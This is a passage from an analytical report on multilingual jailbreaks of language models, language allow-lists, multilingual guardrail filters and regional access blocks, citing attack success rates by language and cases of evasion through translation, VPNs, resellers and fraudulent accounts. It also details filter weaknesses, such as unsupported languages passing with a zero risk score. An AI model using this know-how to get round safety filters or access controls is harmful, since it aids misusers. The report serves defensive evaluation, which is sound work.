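*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on 12 languages, on six high-resource languages, on English alone and on everything except English. The average attack success rate in low-resource languages was 18.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 59% for a version without its safety training, which was the starting point for retraining. Nearly all the retrained versions ended below 10%. *How I Aligned Your Model* cites this work as evidence that English-only training carries over unevenly.

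Newer models probably respond better because they can handle more languages before safety training starts, which fits the explanation from Shen and colleagues. Training data and methods have also improved, and no study has separated these causes.

### When ability arrives before refusal

A model's skill in a language and its tendency to refuse harmful requests in it can improve at different rates, and both affect how much harmful help it gives. Shen and colleagues calculated the harmful rate only from answers that were relevant to the request. Llama 2's chat version gave relevant answers 90.8% of the time in high-resource languages but 36.8% of the time in low-resource ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests that drew harmful help, which was roughly 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. The model was worse at refusing in low-resource languages,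 but it gave harmful help less often because fewer of its answers were relevant.

GPT-4 was much more capable. In Hausa, 76% of its answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so it gave harmful help on about 24% of requests, compared with none in Chinese, Spanish or French. Poor answers no longer gave enough protection, because the model's ability to answer had improved more than its tendency to refuse.

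The models that Aziz and colleagues studied may be at the earlier stage. They scored between 23% and 35% on a general-knowledge test in four low-resource languages, when guessing would score 25%. Either the models knew very little in these languages or the test measured their knowledge badly. Their low refusal rates show a weakness in safety training, but their answers may not have been very useful.

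Teaching a model a new language can weaken the refusals it already has. Dan and colleagues cite a study in which this happened even though all the new training text was harmless. A developer that improves its model's Hausa therefore needs to test refusals again, even if it does not plan to offer the product in Hausa.

Taking Hausa off a list of supported languages changes neither the model's weak refusals in Hausa nor its knowledge. The model can still connect a question in Hausa to what it learned from English text, because its internal states are shared across languages. Retraining, by contrast, made Llama 3.1 8B much safer across dozens of languages.

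## What does a language filter achieve?

Retraining takes work and can weaken some of the model's other skills, so a developer might prefer to block text in languages where the model is poor at refusing harmful requests. A language allow-list can stop translation attacks this way, at least when it recognises the language of the text. Attackers can still switch to a permitted language, so the filter's value depends on how much less help they get there.

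### How an allow-list decides

LLM Guard, a set of filters from the security company Protect AI, includes a simple allow-list. As Protect AI's *Language Scanner* explains, the developer names the permitted languages, and the scanner handles each prompt in three steps:

1. A small language-detection model scores the prompt against each language it knows.
2. The scanner ignores any language that scores below a set threshold.
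3. It compares what remains with the developer's list and accepts or rejects the prompt. If nothing reached the threshold, it accepts the prompt and gives it a risk score of zero.

The check takes little computing time. In Protect AI's tests, it took about a quarter of a second on an ordinary cloud server and about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor with optimised software.

The detection model's card, which Clarifai reproduces, reports 99.77% accuracy on a held-out part of the dataset that the model's developer used for training. Messages to a chatbot can be much less tidy than that data, and Protect AI gives no error rates for the kinds of message most likely to cause problems.

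Short messages contain few clues to their language. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and "no" is a word in several languages. Messages that mix languages are also hard to classify, because a scanner that gives the whole prompt one label may accept a long English text containing one sentence of Zulu. Checking each sentence separately would catch more of these, but the scanner would have less text for each decision. NeuralTrust's *language detection comparative analysis* praises a detector of the same type for handling short and mixed text well, though NeuralTrust sells AI security products.

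A detector may fail to match transliterated text, such as Hindi in Latin letters, or a language it doesn't support to any language. Protect AI says the scanner supports 22 languages but lists 20, and Zulu, Bengali and Korean aren't among them. The detector has no label for Zulu, so it must either label it as another language or give every language a low score. If it labels a Zulu prompt as Swahili, a scanner set to allow only English rejects the prompt by luck, but if every score is low, the scanner lets it through.

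That default could make the filter fail where a developer most needs it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in Hindi written in Latin letters. Rejecting uncertain text would prevent that but also turn away ordinary users. If the detector were unsure about 3% of a million harmless English messages, the stricter rule would block 30,000 of them.

Some products leave these choices to the customer. The sample settings in F5's *Language Identification* have an empty list of permitted languages and rejection switched off, so a company that copied them unchanged would have text labelled by language but not blocked. The tool can also check the model's answers, which matters because someone can write in English and ask for a reply in another language.

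### Attackers can choose the language

Translating a rejected prompt into a permitted language is easy. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* mentions an open-source translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. An allow-list therefore does little to reduce attempts, except by people who won't bother to translate.

It can still lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker knows which language works best and uses it. The most a filter can take away from him is

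*gain = (highest success rate in any language) − (highest success rate in a permitted language)*

The benefit of a language filter depends on the least safe language it still allows, not on the model's average safety across languages. A developer could block 50 languages in which the model is fairly unsafe and gain nothing because the worst one was still allowed. The filter also does nothing against people who never thought of switching from English.

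The table applies the formula to a filter that permits only English. Success rates are percentages and gains are percentage points. Each row uses figures from a single study, because rates from different studies aren't comparable.

| Model and type of attack | Highest rate in any language tested | Rate in English | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), translation only | 53.1 (Zulu) | 1.0 | 52.1 | Yong and colleagues |
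| GPT-4 (2023), translation or an English jailbreak | 55.8 (English) | 55.8 | 0 | Yong and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, translation only | 47.5 | 11.5 | 36.0 | Atil and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, formal-logic jailbreak | 80.0 (English) | 80.0 | 0 | Atil and colleagues |
| Grok family, translation only | 22.0 (English) | 22.0 | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3, translation only | 17.4 (isiZulu) | 10 or less | 7 to 17 | Marx and Dunaiski |

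On these figures, an English-only filter would not have made Grok safer. It gave unsafe answers most often in English, followed by Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) and Bengali (12.3%). The gap between English and Bengali was larger in the versions that answer without reasoning first (35.4% and 18.8%) than in those that reason first (10.0% and 6.8%).

For DeepSeek, the filter's gain must be between about 7 and 17 points. Marx and Dunaiski don't state the English rate in their text, but they report that it was the lowest and that only isiZulu and Kiswahili exceeded 10%.

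Even that may be partly an accident of sampling, since 17.4% was only about eight requests, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that if a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of five languages, and each is tested with 50 cases, the best and worst languages will differ by 9.7 percentage points on average through chance alone. Marx and Dunaiski tested five languages with 47 requests each. A developer who based an allow-list on results like these might block a language that scored badly only by chance.

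The formula's result also depends on which automatic judge scores the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares several such judges on the same kinds of attack, with 50 requests per model. On the model Qwen3, one judge counted 58% of low-resource-language attacks as successful, compared with 34% for the best other method. By that judge's figures, blocking those languages would lower the highest attack success rate by 24 points. Another judge counted none of the low-resource-language attacks as successful, compared with 50% for the best other method, so by its figures blocking the languages would not lower the highest rate.

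### Other jailbreaks and repeated attempts

Two of the zeros in the table come from jailbreaks. An attacker picks a method as well as a language, and a language filter has no effect on an English jailbreak that was popular in 2023. That jailbreak got past GPT-4's refusals 55.8% of the time, slightly more often than translation into Zulu.

More recent evidence supports this. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, a 2026 study, tested a jailbreak that raised compliance with general harmful requests from almost zero to 80–90%. Using it in a lower-resource language made it less effective. This was a pilot, and the language wasn't truly low-resource.

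One exception is the jailbreak that worked far better on GPT-4o in Bengali than in English. An English-only filter would have reduced its success by 67 points for someone who knew no other jailbreak. The weakest language can depend on both the model and the jailbreak, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new model and each important new jailbreak.

An attacker can also try the same request in several languages. The 79% success rate against GPT-4 in 2023 counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages. The rates for single languages ranged from 16.0% in Guarani to 53.1% in Zulu. An English-only filter would have cut the success rate by 52 percentage points for an attacker who used only Zulu, and by 78 points for one who tried all four languages. If the second attacker could fall back on the English jailbreak, the filter would still have cut the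 rate by 23 points.

A language filter could also be useful for Grok if attackers try each request in several languages. If Javanese, Swahili and Bengali worked only for requests that already worked in English, trying all four languages would succeed 22% of the time, the same as English alone. If success in each language were independent, the rate would be about 51%. A fair comparison would also allow four attempts in English. But Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so switching languages may help an attacker more than repeating the request in English.

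An allow-list is probably most useful to companies that run a small open-weight model on their own servers. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba but 10% in Thai, one of the languages Meta supports. Restricting the model to Meta's supported languages would have lowered the highest compliance rate to about 10%, at least for plain requests. Few of these companies could retrain the model in dozens of languages, but any of them could install a filter. A determined person could still download the same model and run it without one.

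### A service in one little-spoken language

Suppose a developer offers a chatbot only in Guarani, which is widely spoken in Paraguay but has little text online. People who don't speak Guarani can still use the chatbot through a translation program, and Google's could already translate English into Guarani in 2023. The restriction therefore keeps out only those would-be misusers who don't hear of the chatbot or don't bother to translate.

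Those who do bother may find that the model rarely refuses. When Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful requests in Guarani, it refused 18% of them, compared with 99% in English. But it gave harmful answers to only 16%, and its replies to the other 66% were unclear. Some were nonsense, and in others GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. In Hmong, it refused less than 5% of the requests, and 67% of its replies were unclear.

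So a Guarani-only service would have been less safe than an English one, but much less dangerous than you would expect from its refusal rate. Zulu was worse than Guarani on both measures, because GPT-4 refused 17% of requests and gave unclear answers to only 30%. Restricting GPT-4 to Zulu would have removed the language with the strongest safeguards and left only the weakest one tested.

Poor language skills protect small models even more. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that attacks generally succeeded more often in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. It attributes the low success rates in languages such as Swahili to models that couldn't write coherent text, and warns against treating those rates as evidence of refusal. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, makes this distinction by sorting replies into jailbroken,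 refused and deflected, where deflected means that the model failed to understand.

This kind of protection also limits every legitimate user, because a model that can't explain a crime in Guarani probably can't explain a tax form in Guarani either. A developer who wanted a good Guarani service would have to train the model to refuse harmful requests in the language as well as to use it well.

Weaker language skills don't stop a persistent attacker, however. When native speakers held conversations for Marx and Dunaiski, 58% of those in isiXhosa ended in harmful answers, compared with 88% in English. Confining an attacker to isiXhosa would therefore have reduced harmful answers but not prevented them. Limiting a system to a regional language also doesn't keep out jailbreaks developed in other languages. *IndicJR* (2026) found that attacks written in English carried over to South Asian languages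 at average rates from about 59% in Nepali and Odia to 70% in Urdu and Hindi.

### Screening every language instead

A developer can also accept every language and use a guardrail filter to detect harmful requests in all of them. This addresses the harm directly and lets legitimate speakers keep using the system, but the filter may be weak in the same languages as the model.

Suppose a model answers 53% of harmful requests in Zulu. If a filter independently catches 97% of such requests, only 1.6% get harmful answers, which is almost as good as blocking Zulu. If the filter catches half, about 27% still get harmful answers. A filter can therefore replace an allow-list of languages only if it works in the languages where the model's own safeguards are weakest.

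Commercial filters don't work equally well in every language. ML6's *Language is the weakest link in AI security* (2026) summarises a test of four filters, from Cisco, Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. An attack that they blocked 97 times out of 100 in English got through more often in Dutch or German, and more often still in less common languages. Part of the difference between products was deliberate. AWS confirmed that it blocks less to give developers a smoother experience.

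The original report, by Sendín (2026) in *Inside AI Guardrails*, used 80,000 prompts in Dutch. Cisco's product did best, with an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a filter with 84.5% on both would get this score. Dutch is far from neglected, so this top score is not encouraging for Yoruba. Cisco has used the benchmark to promote its product.

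Researchers have done better in some languages by training filters for them. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model into a filter for Southeast Asia, using 14,800 examples and two consumer graphics cards. They tested it on more than 266,000 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that two existing filters caught.

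| Filter | Harmful prompts in English | Same prompts in the other nine languages | Jailbreaks in all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60 | 29 | 22 |

SEALGuard caught 97% of harmful and jailbreak prompts combined, and 99% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of harmless prompts. Its base model caught 15%, so nearly all the improvement came from the extra training.

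The test was probably easier than real use. Shan and colleagues made the other nine versions with Google Translate and drew the training and test prompts from the same collections. The harmless prompts came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the filter may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Still, the project shows that a small team can build a filter for Lao without much money.

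Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, offer some evidence that such filters also work in languages they weren't trained on. They trained a jailbreak detector to give similar internal representations to prompts with the same intention, whatever the language. Its F1 score was 98.5%, and 97.1% on those new languages. Their dataset was small, with 3,471 prompts in 11 languages.

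Safety filters trained only in English sometimes also work in other major European languages. IBM trained its Granite Guardian filters only in English, and they did well on an independent benchmark that included French, German, Italian and Spanish, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM's researchers credited the multilingual model on which the filters were built.

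### Translating before checking

Another approach is to translate text into English before filtering it, because filters work best in English. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system that detects the language of a text, translates it into English if necessary, and passes the result to a safety model. They trained the translator partly on harmful text because they suspected that ordinary translators were trained on too little of it.

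X-Guard classified 97.2% of texts correctly in English but 70.4% across 132 languages. It was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B in Hindi (85% against 73%) but less accurate in French (70% against 87%), so translating a text first can work worse than classifying the original. On 100 prompts that placed one question between others in different languages, X-Guard was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 62%.

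A filter that translates questions before checking them can fail if the translation loses the harmful part. Native speakers who reviewed a well-known test set for Zhang and colleagues rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. In one Bengali version, a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling medicine. If something similar happened inside X-Guard, the filter would check a harmless question while the chatbot received the original. A developer could avoid this mismatch by giving the chatbot the same translation. A Guardrails AI tool does something similar with a model's output, translating text in the wrong language into the expected one.

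Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tried to avoid both translation and training. They collected 13,811 known jailbreaks in English and used an existing multilingual model to turn each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For a new prompt *x* in any language, the filter computes

*s(x) = the highest value of f(x) · c over all known jailbreaks c*

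where *f(x)* is the prompt's list of numbers, scaled to length one like those in the collection. It blocks the prompt if *s(x)* reaches a threshold.

The team tested the filter in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic on four collections of prompts. It cut successful jailbreaks by 96.2% on one collection of standard, template-like attacks, but by only 18.6% on the most varied collection. When the team limited false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the filter caught 3.3% of the varied collection's harmful prompts in English and up to 6.4% in the other languages. Since English had the lowest rate, the failure had little to do with language. The filter recognises attacks that resemble old ones, and the requests in the varied collection did not resemble them.

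The 96.2% may also have come with many false alarms. On the same collection, with false alarms limited to 1%, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of harmful prompts. In a separate test, a setting that caught 98% of the harmful English prompts also flagged 80% of the harmless ones.

Filters described as having wide coverage still miss hateful statements and flag harmless ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested three such filters on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults. PolyGuard, which its developers trained in 17 languages, missed 0.7% of these in English, 16% in Arabic and 40% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged 57% to 69% of harmless statements chosen to look like hate, depending on the language.

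A bigger filter didn't help in the worst cases. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a filter that reportedly covers 119 languages, missed 77% in romanised Hindi, compared with 72% for a version less than a tenth its size. All three filters were being used outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. But romanised Hindi is in everyday use, and both content filters and language detectors handle it poorly.

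### What speakers of excluded languages lose

An allow-list blocks everyone who writes in an excluded language, whatever they ask. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that low-resource languages have about 1.2 billion speakers. Many of these speakers also know a more widely spoken language, but those who don't are likely to have the fewest alternatives.

Ordinary users can use a translation program, just as misusers can, but the two groups differ in how much delay they will tolerate. By the friction formula, five extra minutes of translating would put off 63% of ordinary users whose patience averages five minutes, but fewer than 1% of misusers whose patience averages ten hours. The filter would then mainly turn away ordinary users.

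A rough count shows how the alternatives compare. Imagine 100,000 requests a day in an excluded language, of which 100 are harmful:

- An allow-list blocks all 100,000, and the people behind the harmful ones can try again in English.
- A filter as good as SEALGuard was in its own test would block 97 harmful requests and about 600 harmless ones.
- A filter that was right only 70% of the time for both kinds would block 70 harmful requests and about 30,000 harmless ones.

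Screening is clearly better than an allow-list where a good filter exists. Where the only filter for a language is as poor as the last one, a developer cannot easily make a system both safe and useful, and an allow-list is at least easy to explain to the people it excludes.

Screening can also treat speakers of different languages unequally. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study published by Mozilla.ai, applied identical policies to English and Farsi answers from a humanitarian chatbot and found that the guardrails scored them differently. So a refugee who asks for advice in Farsi may get different service from one who asks in English, even though the developer supports both languages.

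Excluding a language also means the developer sees fewer ordinary conversations in that language, which makes it harder to learn where the model fails. A temporary exclusion is easier to defend if the developer uses the time to test and retrain the model in that language, and says what result would end the exclusion.

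## Do regional blocks keep people out?

Unlike a language filter, a regional block relies on evidence of location, which users can fake or buy. Many people in blocked countries get access this way, including scientists, programmers, AI companies and government propagandists. A block may still reduce harm by making access less reliable and by giving the developer grounds to close accounts, but nobody has measured how much misuse it prevents.

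### Scientists in blocked countries

OpenAI prohibits the use of ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early on, users needed a network address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these restrictions worked by looking for traces of ChatGPT in scientists' writing.

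Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish abstracts of scientific papers, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The classifier combines four standard methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if their average estimate is above 50%. It did better than two commercial detectors, including on papers whose authors had declared using AI.

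The team applied it to preprints, papers posted online before formal publication. By August 2023, researchers had used ChatGPT to help with an estimated 12.6% of abstracts. The share was 22.3% in preprints from China and 11.1% in those from countries where ChatGPT was legal. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the public only at the end of that month, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. Foreign co-authors don't explain it either, because the team counted a preprint as blocked in its statistical tests only if no author had legal access.

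The classifier also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, presumably almost all by mistake. These mistakes were about as common in permitted countries as in blocked ones, or more common, so they can't explain the gap.

Higher use in China doesn't prove that the block had no effect. Chinese scientists may have needed more help with English than others did, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. To account for this need, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the blocked countries. But this assumes that scientists in all these countries wanted ChatGPT about equally. More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so anything unusual about Chinese science could affect the result.

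The block may have delayed some people's use of ChatGPT. In the first ten weeks, when it was the only major public chatbot, use did not differ significantly between blocked and permitted countries. In computing, physics and related fields, estimated use was 2.1 points lower in blocked countries, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Use was still low everywhere, so a gap of that size could have been large relative to total use.

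Abstracts are also an imperfect measure of access. Scientists in permitted countries might have used ChatGPT for other tasks and written their own abstracts. Polishing an abstract takes one short session, perhaps on a friend's account, whereas a scammer or hacker may need access for months. Bao and colleagues add that scientists may have more skill or motivation to get round a block than other workers do.

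### Italy's ban

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT allows a rare before-and-after comparison. The country's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban late that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

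That figure comes from a single measure, the chance that a developer published a finished version of some software on a given day. That chance was normally about 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points, but only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity on GitHub didn't change measurably.

The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It again found a fall in finished versions, but the results for overall output differed. Less experienced developers in Italy became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days of the ban, while the likelihood barely changed for experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT had been slowing beginners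 down. The 50% figure is therefore a poor measure of what Italians lost, and neither paper's coding results directly show how many of them lost access.

The evidence on evasion is more direct. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. The increase faded over the next three days, possibly because people had found what they needed. The number of Italians using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about a tenth that week, but use of the ordinary entry points didn't change significantly. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, so they can't show what share of ChatGPT's users got back in.

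Getting around the block was also easier for Italians than for people in China. Many already had accounts and only needed to hide their location, whereas a new user in China also needed a foreign phone number. But the Italian ban came almost without warning, so few people could have prepared for it.

### Buying access from a reseller

People who don't want to disguise their own location can pay a reseller. The reseller passes each request to the developer through an account that appears to be in a permitted country, then sends back the answer. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated this trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Her evidence comes largely from public discussions and informal conversations, so it is a better guide to how the market works than to its size.

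Qian describes a chain of small businesses in which some obtain accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment methods, and a reseller in the middle keeps the service running. Other traders buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers. Hardly anyone controls the whole chain. If a developer bans one reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

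Anthropic has tightened its block several times. Since September 2025 it has refused any company more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the company operates. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that suppliers have found ways around identity checks too, including recruiting people in poorer countries to pass them. She says in her acknowledgements that she can still use Claude in mainland China without triggering the check. Nationality is even harder to establish, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when export controls barred foreign nationals.

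A regional block does not always make access more expensive. Qian found resellers charging 70% to 90% less than the official price. They share subscriptions among many customers and exploit free credits and educational discounts, and some may use accounts bought with stolen cards. They can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit by selling customers' conversations as training data, though Qian could not establish how common this is.

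Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated what resellers' customers get for their money. They identified 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. At the two AI conferences where the search began, 92 papers had public code that used a model through an online service, and 21 of those used a reseller. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the 17 had closed before the team wrote up its results.

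The team then tested eight models at each of three resellers, or 24 services in all. It used fingerprinting, which means comparing a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 services, the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. In tests on models whose identity was known, the method wrongly flagged 3% of correctly labelled services, so false positives should account for only about one of the 11.

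The failure rate in Qian's summary covers only three of the 17 resellers, although the summary gives the impression that the audit tested them all. The summary also exaggerates how often customers fail to get an American model. Two of the eight models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Of the 18 services that advertised an OpenAI or Google model, 11 matched the right one and four matched a newer or larger model from the same company. Only three seemed to be open-weight substitutes, such as a small Chinese model sold as GPT-5. So 15 of the 18 apparently provided an American model that customers in China were not supposed to have.

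The resold models didn't always work properly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers but scored only about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% when the team bought access from Google. The researchers couldn't determine why. Resold Gemini was also less useful for harmful purposes. With one jailbreak, its answers scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for the official version. Results for other models were mixed, and resold GPT-5-mini sometimes gave slightly more harmful answers than the original.

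### AI companies with thousands of accounts

The largest known evasions involve distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common and legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it on Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

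That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account. A program could complete that many in a few hours, so an account could be useful even if it didn't last long. Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

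In September 2026, three US agencies extended the accusation to more companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to those accused. According to the agencies, Chinese companies used resellers to get past regional restrictions. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, the agencies say. They also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. If so, Anthropic's ownership rule did not keep out a company that it plainly covered.

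China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry said that AI companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. That is a reasonable defence of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the agency's questions.

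Reuters also found evidence of distillation when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the review showed Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Some of them may not have needed accounts. Qian found collections of Claude's answers circulating openly online, and regional blocks can't stop people from downloading those.

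Whether distillation increases misuse depends on what people do with the resulting model. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in military or surveillance systems. It also has a commercial reason to object to cheap competitors. But whatever their purpose, the campaigns are good evidence of how well the regional block works, because someone planning a cyberattack could buy the same kind of access.

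### Propaganda, hacking and surveillance

Developers also find people in blocked countries using their models for deliberate harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI banned both groups and found that most of their posts attracted little or no attention.

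Even a perfect block would probably not have prevented the covert campaign in a case from four months earlier. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese models on local computers.

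Google bars Gemini in China, Iran and Russia, according to Bao and colleagues. Yet in late 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea were using it at every stage of their operations. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers' use of AI was still growing at the end of that year and was speeding up their research on targets, deceptive messages and work on malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes an Iranian group that used AI models to search for official email addresses. Government-backed hackers can work from other countries, so these cases don't all show someone getting round a block from inside a barred country.

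Some of the more serious cases involve Claude. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) describes an espionage operation that used Claude to automate much of its hacking. The operation targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises another case, in which a religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office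 that used an AI assistant to carry out thousands of investigations a month.

A block on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would not have covered another case in Anthropic's report. A consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiled files on people from mobile phone data.

It is less clear how much extra harm the models made possible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods, not to gain new abilities. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. The companies were looking at different cases, but models also improved a great deal in that year.

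These reports prove that regional blocks fail against some determined groups. They can't show how often blocks fail, because they include only people who got past a block and whom the developer then caught. They leave out people who gave up at the sign-up page and people who evaded both the block and the monitoring.

### What a leaky block can still do

Defenders of regional blocks can still argue that the blocks make misuse harder. Resold access is cheap but risky. The reseller can read everything a customer sends, and Qian mentions warnings about fraud and blackmail. Someone planning a crime has more to fear from that than an honest programmer does, so the risk might deter some misusers even if it doesn't deter ordinary customers. It wouldn't deter a state agency that can run its own accounts.

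Resold access is also unreliable. A hacker could lose accounts in the middle of an operation or unknowingly receive a weaker model, but this does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer.

Another argument is that evading a block leaves traces. Anthropic caught the Chinese developers partly because their accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI noticed that a group of supposed Hong Kong consultants wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and worked mainland office hours.

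People disagree about how effective better detection can be. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios expects it to weaken companies that depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that private companies' technical defences haven't changed Chinese developers' incentives and will not deter them. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that companies' efforts against misuse had mixed success but were improving, and that companies had to weigh these efforts against keeping access easy for customers.

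Most of this detection would work without a block, because it relies on behaviour that is suspicious in any country. The American agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

A block can even make misusers harder to spot, because it gives honest people a reason to hide their location too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people in a blocked country disguise their location to use a chatbot, and 100 of them intend harm. Even if the developer detects every disguise, only one in 1,000 of the people it finds will be a misuser. Without the block, perhaps only 1,000 people would disguise their location. If they included the same 100 misusers, one in ten would be a misuser. Resellers add to the problem by mixing many customers' requests together. Anthropic found distillation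 requests hidden among unrelated traffic in this way, and when it bans a reseller's account, it doesn't learn who the customers were.

Enforcement is a better argument for blocks. A developer with a regional rule can close an account for breaking it without proving that the user meant harm. This helps when a group splits its work into requests that each look innocent. Like Llama's clause about languages, the rule also influences organisations with something to lose, such as a Chinese-owned company in Singapore with auditors and foreign clients. But such a company may be less likely than most to attack anyone.

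### Users kept out and harm prevented

No published study has compared the amount of misuse with and without a regional block. Bao and colleagues measured scientific writing, and the Italian papers measured programming. Developers could make a rough comparison from their own records. Anthropic, for example, could have compared the number of harmful operations it detected before and after it introduced its ownership rule and identity checks, provided its detection methods stayed the same.

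Until someone does this, any estimate depends on assumptions. The table applies the expected-harm formula from the start of the report to an invented country, assuming that each person makes one attempt. In this example, the block stops 90% of casual misusers but few organised ones.

| Group (all numbers invented) | People without a block | Stopped by the block | Chance of success | Extra harm per success | Expected harm without the block | Expected harm with it |
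|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
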